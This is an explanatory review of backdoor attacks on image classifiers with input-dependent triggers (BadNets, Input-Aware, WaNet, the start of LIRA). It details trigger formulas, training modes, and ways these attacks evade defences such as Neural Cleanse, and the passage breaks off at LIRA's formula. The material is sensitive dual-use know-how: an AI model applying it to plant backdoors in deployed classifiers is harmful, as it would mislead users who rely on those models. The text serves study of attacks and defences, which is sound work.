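# Backdoor attacks with input-dependent triggers when the attacker controls training

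## Backdoored image classifiers and what control of training adds

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as a digit or a kind of traffic sign. A backdoor attack makes such a network label ordinary pictures correctly but return a label the attacker chose when a picture carries a particular change, called the trigger. In the earliest attacks, the trigger was the same small patch on every picture. From 2020, researchers built attacks whose trigger differs from picture to picture. The two best known are Input-Aware, in which a second network generates a new pattern for each image, and WaNet, which warps each image slightly. Both require the attacker to train the network and hand it over finished. People get networks this way because training takes large datasets and a lot of computing, so downloading a trained model or paying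 someone else to train one is cheaper.

### The stamped patch

The earliest of these attacks was BadNets. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, describe a user who has designed a network and sends the design to an outside trainer. The user gets back the trained weights, checks them on images kept in reserve, and accepts the model if its accuracy reaches a figure set in advance. A dishonest trainer therefore has two conditions to satisfy at once. Write x for an ordinary image, y for its correct label and f for the classifier. Write B for the trigger function, the rule that turns x into a triggered image B(x), and c(y) for the label the attacker wants on it. In the notation of Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, the conditions are

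f(x) = y and f(B(x)) = c(y).

The first gets the model past the user's check, and the second is the backdoor.

In BadNets, B is a stamp. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, write it as

B(x) = x(1 − m) + pm,

where the multiplication runs pixel by pixel. The pattern p holds the colours of the patch. The mask m has one number for each pixel: at 0 the original image stays, at 1 the pattern replaces it, and anything between mixes the two. Take a strip of four grey pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, say x = (0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1). Let m = (0, 0, 1, 1) and p = (0, 0, 1, 0), so that the patch is a white pixel followed by a black one. The first two pixels come through unchanged and the last two become 1 and 0, which gives B(x) = (0.2, 0.7, 1, 0). A second image, (0.9, 0.3, 0.6, 0.5), becomes (0.9, 0.3, 1, 0). Both strips now end in the same two pixels, and the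 network can learn to recognise that ending. With 0.2 in the mask in place of each 1, the first strip would end in 0.52 and 0.08, a faint patch with the picture still showing through.

To plant the backdoor, the attacker stamps a random share of the training images, changes their labels to c(y), and trains on stamped and clean images together. Gu and colleagues point out that the behaviour would be easy to build from separate parts, with one network to classify the digit, another to detect the patch, and a final layer that overrides the first network's output when the patch is present. But the user has fixed the architecture, so the attacker has to fit both tasks into the weights of a single ordinary network. In Gu and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, this turned out to be easy, and the first layer of the backdoored network contained filters apparently dedicated to the patch.

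Gu and colleagues used either one bright pixel in the bottom right corner or a small pattern of bright pixels there as the trigger, in a spot that is dark in every clean digit. With the single pixel, they tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The backdoored networks' error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an honest network's. On digits stamped with the trigger, they failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. The user tests the network only on clean images, so the test cannot catch the backdoor. Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. Their backdoored sign detector labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

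### Measures and datasets

Nearly every later paper reports two percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that receive the label the attacker intended.

Which label that is depends on c. In an all-to-one attack c is constant, and every triggered image should come out as a single target class, whatever it shows. In an all-to-all attack each class moves to the next, c(y) = y + 1, and the last goes back to the first. This looks like the harder lesson, since the network must still recognise the digit before it can give the right wrong answer. Gu and colleagues nevertheless got more than 99% of stamped digits mislabelled as planned, with an average error on clean digits of 0.48%, against 0.50% for the honest network. (Their other attack, which turned one chosen digit into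 one other, was narrower than what later papers call all-to-one.)

Four datasets appear repeatedly in this research. MNIST has 60,000 small grey training images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 colour training images of ten kinds of object, each 32 pixels on a side. GTSRB has images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. CelebA has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes instead of classes. Backdoor researchers usually combine three of these attributes (heavy makeup, mouth slightly open, smiling) into eight classes, a scheme that goes back to *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Wen and colleagues, 2020). A backdoored model's clean accuracy should be compared with that of the same network trained without a backdoor. The eight CelebA classes are hard to tell apart, and Salem and colleagues' clean model reached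 only 70% on them, so a backdoored model that scores 70% there has lost no accuracy.

### Who controls the training

Gu and colleagues allow their attacker to add data, change the learning settings, even set the weights by hand, or do anything else during training, but their attack needs very little of this control. It stamps and relabels images, then trains the model in the ordinary way, apart from some adjustments to the step size and batch size where training would not converge. Someone who could only add images to a victim's dataset could do much the same. *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark of attacks and defences by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), accordingly classifies BadNets as data poisoning, where the attacker can alter only the training data, and Input-Aware and WaNet as training-controllable attacks, where the attacker controls both the data and the training process.

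A survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, relates these powers to what a user takes from a third party.

| The user takes | The attacker can change | The user can still change |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset | The training data | Everything, including the data and the training |
| A training service | The data and the training schedule, but not the network's design | The finished model, and the processing of its inputs |
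| A trained model | The data, the training and the model | The processing of inputs, and the model too if its files come with it |

An attack that needs only a poisoned dataset is possible in all three situations. A defence that works on the finished model can also help in all three, if the user has the model's files. Cleaning the dataset helps only users who do their own training.

Control of training matters most for the design of the trigger. An attacker who only poisons data must choose a trigger before the victim starts training, and then rely on the victim's loss function, the quantity that training reduces, to teach the model the backdoor. An attacker who controls training chooses the loss function and can add terms for goals other than predicting the correct labels. Salem and colleagues note that an attacker who expects a particular defence could add a term for evading it.

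An attacker who controls training can also train the trigger together with the model. In Input-Aware, a generator network produces a trigger for each image. Each training step adjusts the generator towards patterns that the classifier responds to, and adjusts the classifier towards responding to them. An attacker who can only poison the data could at best do this with a substitute for the victim's model.

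Some attacks add training modes that use other kinds of examples besides clean and triggered ones. In Input-Aware's cross-trigger mode, the attacker puts a trigger made for one image onto a different image and keeps the correct label, so that the network learns to ignore triggers made for other images. WaNet's noise mode similarly uses wrongly warped images to teach the network to ignore incorrect warps. The cross-trigger mode depends more on control of training, because its examples keep changing as the generator that makes them learns. WaNet's warp is fixed before training begins, and its noise-mode examples are ordinary pairs of image and label, so in principle someone could add them to a dataset beforehand.

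Customers who hand over training give up whole families of defence. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 backdoor defences, divides them by whether they act before, during or after training. Before training, a defender can remove suspicious images from the dataset. During training, a defender can change how the model learns. In anti-backdoor learning, one of the methods that Wu and colleagues describe, the defender tracks the loss on each image in the first rounds. Networks fit poisoned images faster than clean ones, so the defender can identify the images that are likely to be poisoned and make the model unlearn them.

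A customer who receives a finished model can do neither. Even a customer who supplied the dataset gains nothing by cleaning it first, because the trainer can poison the images after receiving them. The customer still has the model itself, usually a small set of trusted clean images, and control over the model's inputs. With these, the customer can inspect or repair the model before using it, or screen input images during use.

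For this reason, Nguyen and Tran do not test training-time defences in either of their papers. The choice fits their scenario, but their results therefore do not show whether those defences would work. A defender who obtained the poisoned images used to train an Input-Aware model might well find them easy to pick out.

### One trigger for every image

A stamped patch works on every image, and many early defences relied on this. The defender derives a candidate trigger from the model, applies it to a set of clean images and checks whether their predicted class changes. Neural Cleanse, the best known of these methods, searches for the smallest such trigger for each class. Salem and colleagues mention an even simpler remedy: a defender who obtains one triggered image can extract the patch, use it to build a new training set, and fine-tune the model to remove the backdoor.

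Nguyen and Tran call the shared trigger an "Achilles heel", and claim in the introduction to Input-Aware that a trigger that varies with the input breaks the founding assumption of "all current defense methods". That claim is too strong, because their own review of the defences makes exceptions for Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that lie dormant on clean images, and Mode Connectivity, which looks for a cleaner model on a path between two compromised ones. Neither method searches for a trigger. In the WaNet paper, Nguyen and Tran instead describe the defences' common assumption as the belief that triggers are image patches. Both assumptions fit Neural Cleanse equally well, but an attacker can violate one without violating the other.

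Salem and colleagues had already built three attacks that vary the trigger's pattern and location, unlike what they call static triggers, which keep both fixed. In the simplest, Random Backdoor, the attacker draws the patch's pixel values at random each time and places the patch at a random spot from a permitted set. This attack needs only poisoned data. In the second, the Backdoor Generating Network, a generator turns random numbers into patches and is trained jointly with the classifier. The third also gives the generator the target class, so that patches for different classes can share the same locations. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored models kept a clean accuracy of about 92%, against 92.4% for a clean model, and the ASR was close to 100%.

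The patch does not depend on the image beneath it in any of the three attacks. For a single target class, Salem and colleagues require that any trigger from the set, at any permitted location on any image, produce the target label. Each patch is therefore still a universal trigger, and there are a great many for a defender to find. Yet Salem and colleagues report that their attacks got past Neural Cleanse and other defences. Apparently, the variety of triggers alone can make a search fail in practice, even though finding any one of them would have been enough to expose the model.

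### "Static" and "dynamic"

Papers differ in what they call a "dynamic" trigger. Salem and colleagues use the word for triggers whose pattern and location vary, even if only by chance. Nguyen and Tran use it in the title of Input-Aware for a trigger that is a function of the image, and most later writers have followed them. Abad and colleagues treat "dynamic" and "sample-specific" as synonyms, as do two papers on detection, *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) and *DeBackdoor* (2025). In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used WaNet to represent dynamic attacks.

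BackdoorBench is the exception, because it uses the two terms in separate classifications. In the January 2024 version, Wu and colleagues list both Input-Aware and WaNet as sample-specific and static. In the July revision, they move Input-Aware to dynamic but keep WaNet as static. A reader who takes "static" in Salem and colleagues' sense would wrongly conclude that WaNet puts the same mark on every image.

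The entry makes sense if a trigger counts as static whenever the rule that produces it is fixed. WaNet's attacker picks one warping field, a map of how far each point of the picture shifts, and applies it to every image. The effect on the pixels still depends on the image, because shifting a stretch of blank sky changes almost nothing while shifting a sharp edge changes a good deal. By the same reasoning, Input-Aware would be static too, since its generator is also a single fixed rule once training ends, and this may explain the January listing.

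"Input-dependent" is the safer term for a trigger whose change to the pixels depends on the image. Read literally, it would cover even the BadNets stamp, which raised the third pixel by 0.6 in one strip of the four-pixel example and by 0.4 in the other. But the stamp leaves identical pixels on every image, and a defender can search for those. Input-Aware and WaNet leave no such common patch.

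## Input-Aware: generating a different trigger for each image

Input-Aware keeps the blending formula of BadNets, B(x) = x(1 − m) + pm, but the mask m and the pattern p vary with the image. A second network, the generator g, takes the clean image and outputs a trigger. Nguyen and Tran write the trigger as t = g(x) and the triggered image as B(x, g(x)). After training both networks, the attacker hands over the classifier and keeps the generator. To use the backdoor, the attacker runs a new image through the generator, blends the resulting trigger into the image and submits the triggered image to the classifier.

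An Input-Aware trigger depends on the pixels of the image, so the attacker needs the image before making the trigger. Gu and colleagues' Post-it note worked on a real stop sign because any photograph of the sign would show the same yellow square. An Input-Aware trigger can't be put on the sign in advance because the photograph it depends on hasn't been taken yet. The attack suits someone who can alter image files before they reach the classifier, and Nguyen and Tran tested it only on image files.

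The generator is an encoder-decoder, a network that compresses a picture into a small internal description and then builds a full-sized picture from it. For CIFAR-10, the encoder halves the width and height three times, from 32 pixels to 4. The decoder doubles them back to 32 and outputs a colour for every pixel. The compression lets the pattern at one spot depend on parts of the picture some distance away.

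### Diversity and non-reusability

A network that takes an image as input can still ignore it and output the same pattern every time. Nguyen and Tran therefore define a strict version of the attack, with two requirements. One is diversity. There must be some number ε greater than zero such that, for every two different images x_i and x_j,

‖g(x_i) − g(x_j)‖ / ‖x_i − x_j‖ > ε.

The double bars denote size, usually the square root of the sum of squares, so the fraction compares the distance between two triggers with the distance between their images. Two triggers may be similar if their images are, but very different images must have clearly different triggers.

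The other requirement is non-reusability. A trigger made for one image must do nothing on another:

f(B(x_i, g(x_j))) = y_i for i ≠ j.

The four-pixel strips from the BadNets example illustrate what this requires of the classifier. The mask is still (0, 0, 1, 1), so the trigger replaces the last two pixels. Suppose the generator produces the ending (1, 0) for the first strip, (0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1), and the ending (0.3, 0.8) for the second, (0.9, 0.3, 0.6, 0.5).

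| Strip after blending | Trigger made for | Required label |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.7, 1, 0) | This strip | Target class |
| (0.2, 0.7, 0.3, 0.8) | The other strip | Correct class |
| (0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.8) | This strip | Target class |
| (0.9, 0.3, 1, 0) | The other strip | Correct class |

Each ending of the strip appears once with the target class and once with a correct class, so the classifier cannot learn the backdoor from the last two pixels alone, as it could in BadNets. It has to recognise which ending goes with which beginning.

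Diversity does not guarantee non-reusability. A generator could make a different trigger for every image and have all of them work on any image, much as Salem and colleagues' random patches do. A model that Nguyen and Tran trained without the non-reusability requirement had this flaw. However, a working backdoor with non-reusable triggers must have distinct triggers, at least for images outside the target class. If two such images had the same trigger, B(x_i, g(x_j)) and B(x_i, g(x_i)) would be the same picture, and the classifier would have to give it both the correct label and the target label. The diversity requirement therefore adds little in principle, but it proved indispensable in training.

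Non-reusability is also too strict if taken literally. Two nearly identical photographs of the same road sign will almost certainly get nearly identical triggers, so swapping the triggers will hardly change either picture. The classifier would have to change its output because of a tiny difference in pixels. The trained models met the condition for 88% to 97% of random pairs of test images, depending on the dataset, but random pairs seldom contain two such similar photographs.

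### Three training modes

Nguyen and Tran turn the requirements into three kinds of training examples. For each image x in the training set, the algorithm picks another image x′ at random and generates a trigger for each. It then randomly chooses which kind of example the classifier trains on, using attack mode with probability 0.1, cross-trigger mode with probability 0.1, and clean mode otherwise. For a batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images, with "airplane" as the target class, the average result is as follows:

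| Mode | Images | What the classifier receives | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80 | The image alone | Its correct class |
| Attack | 10 | The image with its own trigger | Airplane |
| Cross-trigger | 10 | The image with the trigger made for x′ | Its correct class |

The draws are independent, so one batch might contain seven attack images and the next thirteen. About one attack image in ten already shows an aeroplane, so a batch of 100 has roughly nine false labels.

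Suppose x shows a truck and x′ a frog. The truck image has the label "truck" on its own, "airplane" with its own trigger, and "truck" with the frog's trigger. Without the third case, the classifier could learn to output "airplane" whenever an image contained anything like a generated pattern. Cross-trigger images make that shortcut produce errors, so the classifier has to learn whether the pattern matches the image. Nguyen and Tran use this matching to explain why heat maps of the regions behind the classifier's decision spread out instead of centring on the trigger.

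The attacker does not need to store a trigger for each training image. The generator makes triggers for test images that neither network has seen, and these activate the backdoor almost every time. A reviewer of Nguyen and Tran's NeurIPS paper worried that triggers that depend on the image might fail when the images change in character. The results only partly address this concern, because the test images come from the same datasets as the training images. They don't show how well the generator would work on pictures taken with a different camera or in different weather.

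### The losses

Training reduces the sum of two quantities. The first, the classification loss L_cla, is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and the label in the table above. For a single image, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives that label. If the truck carries its own trigger and the classifier gives "airplane" a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6, and at a probability of 0.9 it is about 0.1.

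In attack mode, each training step adjusts both networks to lower this loss. In cross-trigger mode, each step adjusts the classifier in the same way and moves the frog's trigger towards patterns that leave the truck recognisable.

The second quantity is the diversity loss,

L_div = ‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖.

L_div is the inverse of the ratio in the diversity requirement. The two strips are 0.92 apart, and their patterns, with endings (1, 0) and (0.3, 0.8), are 1.06 apart, so L_div is 0.87. If the generator had given the second strip the ending (0.9, 0.1), the patterns would be only 0.14 apart and the loss would be 6.5. The loss grows without limit as two patterns become identical. Lowering it pushes patterns apart on average but does not guarantee the fixed minimum ε for every pair.

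The total loss is L_total = L_cla + λ_div L_div, where λ_div is the weight of the diversity term. Nguyen and Tran set it to 1. L_div does not involve the classifier, so it trains only the generator. The algorithm computes L_div for every image, including the 80 in clean mode. The classifier receives these images without a trigger, so L_cla has no effect on the generator, and for most images the generator is trained only on diversity.

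The results are not very sensitive to the choice of 0.1 for both probabilities. Nguyen and Tran varied each from 0.025 to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 while holding the other at 0.1, and the models stayed accurate in all three modes. More cross-trigger examples raised cross-trigger accuracy, the share of images classified correctly when they carry another image's trigger, from 80% to 93%. More attack examples brought the ASR close to 100%. They also raised cross-trigger accuracy, a result Nguyen and Tran call surprising but do not explain.

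### The mask and the pattern

Nguyen and Tran's algorithm trains the generator that makes the pattern, and combines the pattern with a mask that they call "pre-defined". A reimplementation documented on TrojanVision's *dynamic* page uses one generator for the pattern and another for the mask. The mask generator trains separately, by default for 25 epochs (passes through the training set). Presumably it trains first and then stays fixed while the pattern generator and the classifier train together, which would fit the word "pre-defined". The mask still differs between images because its generator takes each image as input, so the trigger's location can vary as well as its colours.

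The published paper gives no loss for the mask. The reimplementation trains the mask generator with the diversity loss, applied to masks, and a norm loss on the mask values. The norm loss has a threshold of 0.032 and 100 times the weight of the diversity loss. The two losses conflict because the norm loss keeps mask values low, which preserves most of the original image, while masks can differ much from one another only if some of their values are well above zero.

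Nguyen and Tran do not explain why they fix the mask in advance. One likely reason is that joint training would tend to enlarge it, since a trigger that covered more of the image would be easier for the classifier to detect, and neither L_cla nor L_div limits its size. Freezing the mask beforehand confines the generated pattern to the area the mask already allows.

In *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering*, Do, Harikumar and colleagues retrained the attack from the official code and obtained similar accuracy, so the complete procedure does not depend on one group's training run.

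### Training with parts removed

Nguyen and Tran tested whether the attack needs all its parts by training versions of it on CIFAR-10 with some parts removed. One version kept the cross-trigger mode but dropped the diversity loss, and the generator then gave every image the same pattern. A truck with its own trigger and a truck with the frog's trigger became the same picture, which the classifier was trained to label "airplane" in one mode and "truck" in the other. Training failed to converge, and accuracy on clean, triggered and cross-trigger images stayed at 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

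The diversity loss, a separate term that pushes the generator's patterns apart, is necessary here. Varying the patterns would have resolved the contradiction and lowered the classification loss, but training did not produce varied patterns without this term.

The contradictory labels that Nguyen and Tran blame for the failure cannot be the whole explanation, because they affect only about 20% of the images. A classifier could split its probability evenly between the two labels on those images and still learn to recognise the other 80%. But clean accuracy also fell to 10%, which suggests that something else went wrong when the two networks trained together, and the paper does not identify it.

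Another version dropped both the diversity loss and the cross-trigger mode. The generator again produced a single pattern, but the classifier no longer received contradictory labels. Training converged, and the model behaved like an ordinary BadNets model with a fixed trigger. Giving the generator the image as input is therefore not enough to make the trigger depend on that image, because a single pattern that works on every image already satisfies the classification loss.

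### Adversarial examples and visible patterns

Another NeurIPS reviewer asked why an attacker would need this backdoor. An adversarial example is an image with a small change, computed for that image, that makes an ordinary network misclassify it, and an attacker can produce one without tampering with training. Nguyen and Tran had described dynamic triggers as "hard to differentiate from adversarial noise perturbations", meaning it as an advantage, but the reviewer treated the similarity as a weakness. The reviewer argued that an attacker who controls training has more power than one who only alters inputs and should achieve more with it, yet the triggers were "very visible" and the training took a lot of computation. The reviewer remained unconvinced after reading their reply.

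The objection has some merit. A trained generator produces a trigger in a single pass, without a new search for each image, but an attacker could also train a generator against a clean classifier. Measuring what the backdoor adds would require training the same generator twice, once jointly with the classifier and once with a clean classifier held fixed, and comparing success rates for triggers of equal size. TrojanVision includes an option that freezes the classifier in this way. Nguyen and Tran do not report a comparison of these two setups, so their high ASR alone cannot show how much of the effect comes from corrupting the classifier.

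Nguyen and Tran acknowledge in their conclusion that the patterns are unnatural, and say they aim to make them more realistic and harder for people to notice. The design is probably why the patterns are visible. No term in L_total measures how much the triggered picture resembles the original, and the diversity loss favours patterns that differ strongly from one another. Only the mask limits how much of the picture they alter. A later attack, *IAG* (2025), applies the input-aware idea to models that locate objects in a picture from a written request, and adds a reconstruction loss to make the trigger less conspicuous.

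## WaNet: a slight warp of the whole image as the trigger

Input-Aware's triggers are visible because the generator adds new colours to the picture. WaNet instead shifts what is already there by fractions of a pixel, as if the picture were printed on a rubber sheet and pulled slightly out of shape. Nguyen and Tran chose this change because people quickly spot something that doesn't belong in a picture but are bad at noticing small geometric distortions, which neural networks detect easily.

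The trigger function is

B(x) = W(x, M).

The warping field M holds a horizontal and a vertical offset for every pixel, and the resampling step W redraws the image using those offsets. The attacker chooses M at random once, before training, and uses it for every image, both in training and in later attacks. Training never adjusts M, whereas Input-Aware's generator learns throughout. BackdoorBox, a software toolbox of attacks and defences, accordingly tags Input-Aware as "optimized" but not WaNet. When Nguyen and Tran trained eight CIFAR-10 models, each with its own random field, all reached nearly the same accuracy, so an attacker has little reason to search for a good field.

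### Building the warping field

The field has to be small, so that people don't notice the warp, and smooth, so that the warped picture looks natural. It must also not point outside the picture, which would leave a black or blank margin. An independent random offset for each pixel would fail on smoothness, because neighbouring pixels would move in different directions and edges would look ragged. Nguyen and Tran therefore draw random offsets at only a few control points and fill in the rest by interpolation:

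M = φ(↑(ψ(r) × s)).

The innermost term, r, contains random offsets. The attacker lays a k × k grid of control points over the image and draws a horizontal and a vertical offset for each point, both between −1 and 1. The paper uses k = 4, which gives 16 points and 32 offsets.

The function ψ divides these offsets by their mean absolute value, and s sets the strength. Suppose there were only four offsets: 0.9, −0.3, 0.6 and −0.6. Their mean absolute value is 0.6, so dividing gives 1.5, −0.5, 1 and −1, which have a mean absolute value of 1. Multiplying by the paper's s = 0.5 gives 0.75, −0.25, 0.5 and −0.5. Without the division, the same s would produce different strengths for different fields, and a draw of mostly small numbers would barely distort the image.

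The arrow stands for bicubic upsampling, a standard way to enlarge images by fitting smooth curves through the known values. Here it enlarges the 4 × 4 grid of offsets to one offset pair per pixel. The idea of control points comes from thin-plate splines, an older warping method that can handle points scattered anywhere, but bicubic interpolation is simpler and is enough for a regular grid. Finally, φ clips any offset that would reach beyond the image border.

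In WaNet's released code, s = 0.5 means an average shift of about a quarter of a pixel, though a reader could easily take it to mean half a pixel because the formula does not give the unit of s. The code resamples images with PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.grid_sample*, which measures position across the image on a scale from −1 to 1. In the setting that the code uses, the ends of the scale are the centres of the outermost pixels. A 32-pixel row therefore has 31 steps between neighbouring pixels, each 2/31, or about 0.065, long. Before adding an offset, the code multiplies it by s and divides it by the image's height in pixels. An offset of 1 becomes 0.5/32, or about 0.016, which is 0.24 of a pixel.

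The average shift at the control points is therefore about a quarter of a pixel in each direction. Few points move by more than half a pixel, because the raw numbers cannot exceed 1 and their average size is close to 0.5. The shift in pixels hardly changes with the size of the image, so the default warp still moves things by about a quarter of a pixel on an image 224 pixels wide. Relative to the image's width, that is a seventh of the shift on an image 32 pixels wide.

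### One field, different pixel changes

For each pixel of the warped image, M gives the point in the original to take the colour from. That point usually falls between pixels, so W uses bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four nearest pixels.

If M shifts a pixel's sampling point a quarter of a pixel to the right, the pixel's new value is 0.75 times its own brightness plus 0.25 times that of its right-hand neighbour. On a scale from 0 to 255, a pixel with a brightness of 100 and a neighbour at 140 becomes 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 140 = 110. If the neighbour is also at 100, as in a flat region, the pixel doesn't change. If the neighbour is at 60, the pixel darkens to 90.

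For offsets this small, the general rule is approximately

B(x) − x ≈ ∇x · M.

The gradient ∇x consists of two slopes at each pixel, which measure how quickly the brightness changes horizontally and vertically. The rule multiplies each slope by the matching offset and adds the results. With slopes of 40 to the right and 12 downwards, and offsets of 0.25 right and 0.25 up, the brightness changes by 10 − 3 = 7. The trigger is input-dependent because ∇x varies between images, even though M is the same for all of them. An enlarged picture of the changes would look like a faint outline drawing of the image, with some lines brighter than the original and others darker.

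A completely blank image has zero gradient everywhere, so B(x) equals x and the image cannot carry a trigger. This matters little in practice because photographs always contain some edges and texture, but a warp will be a weaker trigger on smooth images than on detailed ones.

Sharing one field also makes the secret small, since 32 random numbers determine all of M when k = 4. A defender with both a triggered picture and its original could probably estimate M by comparing thousands of pixel values, then test the model on other images warped with that estimate. But the attacker has no reason to supply such a pair.

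### Why the warp is elastic

Rotating or slightly enlarging an image would also move pixels without adding anything to the picture. Nguyen and Tran rejected these affine transformations, and the projective ones that make a flat sign look narrower at one end, because cameras produce them all the time. If the trigger were a five-degree rotation, anyone who photographed a road sign with a slightly tilted camera would activate the backdoor by accident. Training would also be contradictory, because a triggered image could be identical to a clean photograph of the same scene from another position. Nguyen and Tran also randomly crop and rotate the training images, a common way of making a classifier robust, so the network would already be learning to ignore the kind of change meant to activate the backdoor.

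An elastic warp stretches different parts of the image in different directions, which moving a camera around a flat sign does not do. A bent sign or a poor lens can produce a similar distortion, but is very unlikely to reproduce the particular random warp used as the trigger. This makes accidental activation of the backdoor unlikely only if the network ignores other smooth warps.

### Noise mode

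Training on clean images and correctly warped ones is enough to produce a working backdoor. But Nguyen and Tran found that networks trained this way "cheated". The triggers Neural Cleanse recovered from them suggested they had learned pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp.

The network's input is only pixel values, and a quarter-pixel shift changes those values. The network may therefore rely on traces that any resampling would leave or on traces specific to M. Nguyen and Tran do not identify the artefacts, but loss of fine contrast is a plausible one. If a row of pixels alternates between 100 and 140, a shift of a quarter of a pixel to the right turns it into 110, 130, 110, 130, and a shift to the left gives the same values. Both shifts halve the contrast. If only triggered images have been resampled this way, the network can treat the blur as the trigger and never learn the direction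 of any offset.

Noise mode removes this shortcut by adding images that the attacker has warped wrongly and labelled correctly. For each image, training picks one of three modes:

| Mode | Probability | Warping field | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.7 | None | Correct class |
| Attack | 0.1 | M | Target label |
| Noise | 0.2 | M plus fresh random offsets at every pixel | Correct class |

About 20 of every 30 warped images now keep their correct label, so a network that predicted the target class whenever it detected resampling would misclassify most warped images.

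Nguyen and Tran report that making each wrong warp by adding noise to M trains the network more effectively than using a completely different random field, but they don't explain why. Presumably, images with the right overall distortion but the wrong fine detail train the network to respond only when both are right. They describe the noise as Gaussian, which would allow an occasional very large offset, but in their formula and their released test code it is uniform between −1 and 1. The code scales the noise so that it shifts each pixel by at most about half a pixel in each direction, and by about a quarter on average, which makes it as strong as the warp itself.

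In their conference slides on the attack, Nguyen and Tran say that noise mode will "guarantee the uniqueness of warping field". The training examples can't guarantee this, because every wrong warp in them is M with independent noise at each pixel, which makes it ragged. The network never sees a correctly labeled image warped by a second smooth field, drawn from another 32 random numbers. It could satisfy all three modes by responding to any smooth warp of about the right strength. The accuracy that Nguyen and Tran report for noise mode doesn't rule this out, because the test images are also warped by M plus noise. A better test would apply several new smooth fields to clean images and count how many of the warped images the network assigns to the target class.

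In Input-Aware's cross-trigger mode, the wrong triggers are ones that would work on another image. WaNet has no such triggers because M works on every image, so its wrong triggers have to be made by corrupting M.

### Whether WaNet needs control of training

Nguyen and Tran give their attacker "total control over the training process", but WaNet makes little use of it. In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) point out that WaNet changes only the training data and leaves the loss, training schedule and network structure unchanged, so they reimplemented it as data poisoning. BackdoorBox also lists WaNet as "poison-only", but puts Input-Aware under "training-controlled". BackdoorBench lists WaNet as a training-controlled attack because it classifies WaNet by the attacker that Nguyen and Tran assumed, whereas BackdoorBox classifies it by what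 the attack alters.

Still, one advantage of controlling the training is that an image's mode can change from one pass to the next. BackdoorBench's documentation page for *attack.Wanet* describes an implementation that alters images during training, with fixed shares of triggered and wrongly warped images in each batch. If the choice is random each time, then over 100 passes an average image appears about 70 times unchanged, 10 times with the trigger and 20 times with a different wrong warp each time. In a poisoned copy of CIFAR-10, by contrast, 5,000 images always carry the trigger and 10,000 each keep the same wrong warp. The network therefore sees fewer combinations of image and warp, and could memorise some of them.

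An attacker who runs the training can also apply M after cropping and flipping the images, which keeps the warp intact. Someone who only supplies data must warp the images before the victim crops and flips them. Flipping an image mirrors its warp, so the network then has to learn both M and its mirror image.

A data-poisoning attacker also has to get many altered images into the dataset. At its default settings, WaNet alters 30% of the training images, though only 10% carry the trigger. The warp is hard to see, but a person checking the data could notice wrong labels, such as trucks labelled as aeroplanes. A dishonest trainer avoids this risk because they never have to show anyone the altered images.

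Later studies nevertheless often run WaNet at a fixed poisoning rate, the share of training images that carry the trigger and the attacker's label. *FLARE* (2024), which develops a way to remove poisoned images from a dataset, uses a rate of 0.1 on CIFAR-10. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tests a training-time defence at rates up to 0.5. Clean accuracy fell in its WaNet experiments at rates above 0.3, and the paper attributes this to noise mode, which alters another 20% of the images. At a rate of 0.5, only 30% of the images are unaltered.

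WaNet may not work well with few poisoned images. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), WaNet with 500 poisoned images had an ASR of only 29% in one setting and 20% in another, where training repeated each poisoned image 50 times. These results are weak evidence about the original attack, because the experiments used few poisoned images and apparently a clean-label version, in which the attacker warps only images that already belong to the target class. Any backdoor is harder to plant this way, and other clean-label attacks in the paper also did much worse than those that changed the labels.

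Huang and colleagues had more serious trouble with larger images. They trained on 224-pixel-wide images from 30 ImageNet classes and found the default k and s too weak. Even with s doubled to 1 and noise mode switched off, a 4 × 4 grid gave an ASR of 6.87%. The gradient rule probably explains this. An edge that rises from 100 to 140 within one pixel of a small image may take seven pixels in a larger one, so a quarter-pixel shift changes each value by about 1.4 instead of 10. This explanation doesn't depend on who runs the training, so a dishonest trainer using the default field could well have the same problem.

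Huang and colleagues got the attack to work by raising k. The ASR was 91.69% with a 128 × 128 grid and 96.22% with a 224 × 224 grid. But a 224 × 224 grid has a control point at every pixel, so neighbouring offsets are independent of each other. The field loses the smoothness that was supposed to make the warp look natural and resembles the noise that noise mode adds.

When Huang and colleagues switched noise mode back on, the ASR fell from 96.22% to 31.72%. Adding noise to a smooth field produces a clearly different kind of warp, but a ragged field already looks like random jitter, so the network has to distinguish the trigger from the same jitter with more added. They therefore ran their ImageNet experiments without noise mode. This means their ImageNet results for WaNet are for an attack that lacks both the smooth warp and the training mode that Nguyen and Tran introduced to hide it from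 Neural Cleanse.

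## Learning triggers that are small in pixels or in internal activations

The triggers that Input-Aware learns are easy to see, and Nguyen and Tran designed WaNet's fainter warp by hand. From 2021, researchers tried to make triggers both learned and faint by training a generator under an explicit limit on how much it may change the image.

### LIRA: a limit at every pixel

Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, train a generator g that adds faint noise to the image:

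B(x) = x + g(x), with ‖g(x)‖∞ ≤ ε.

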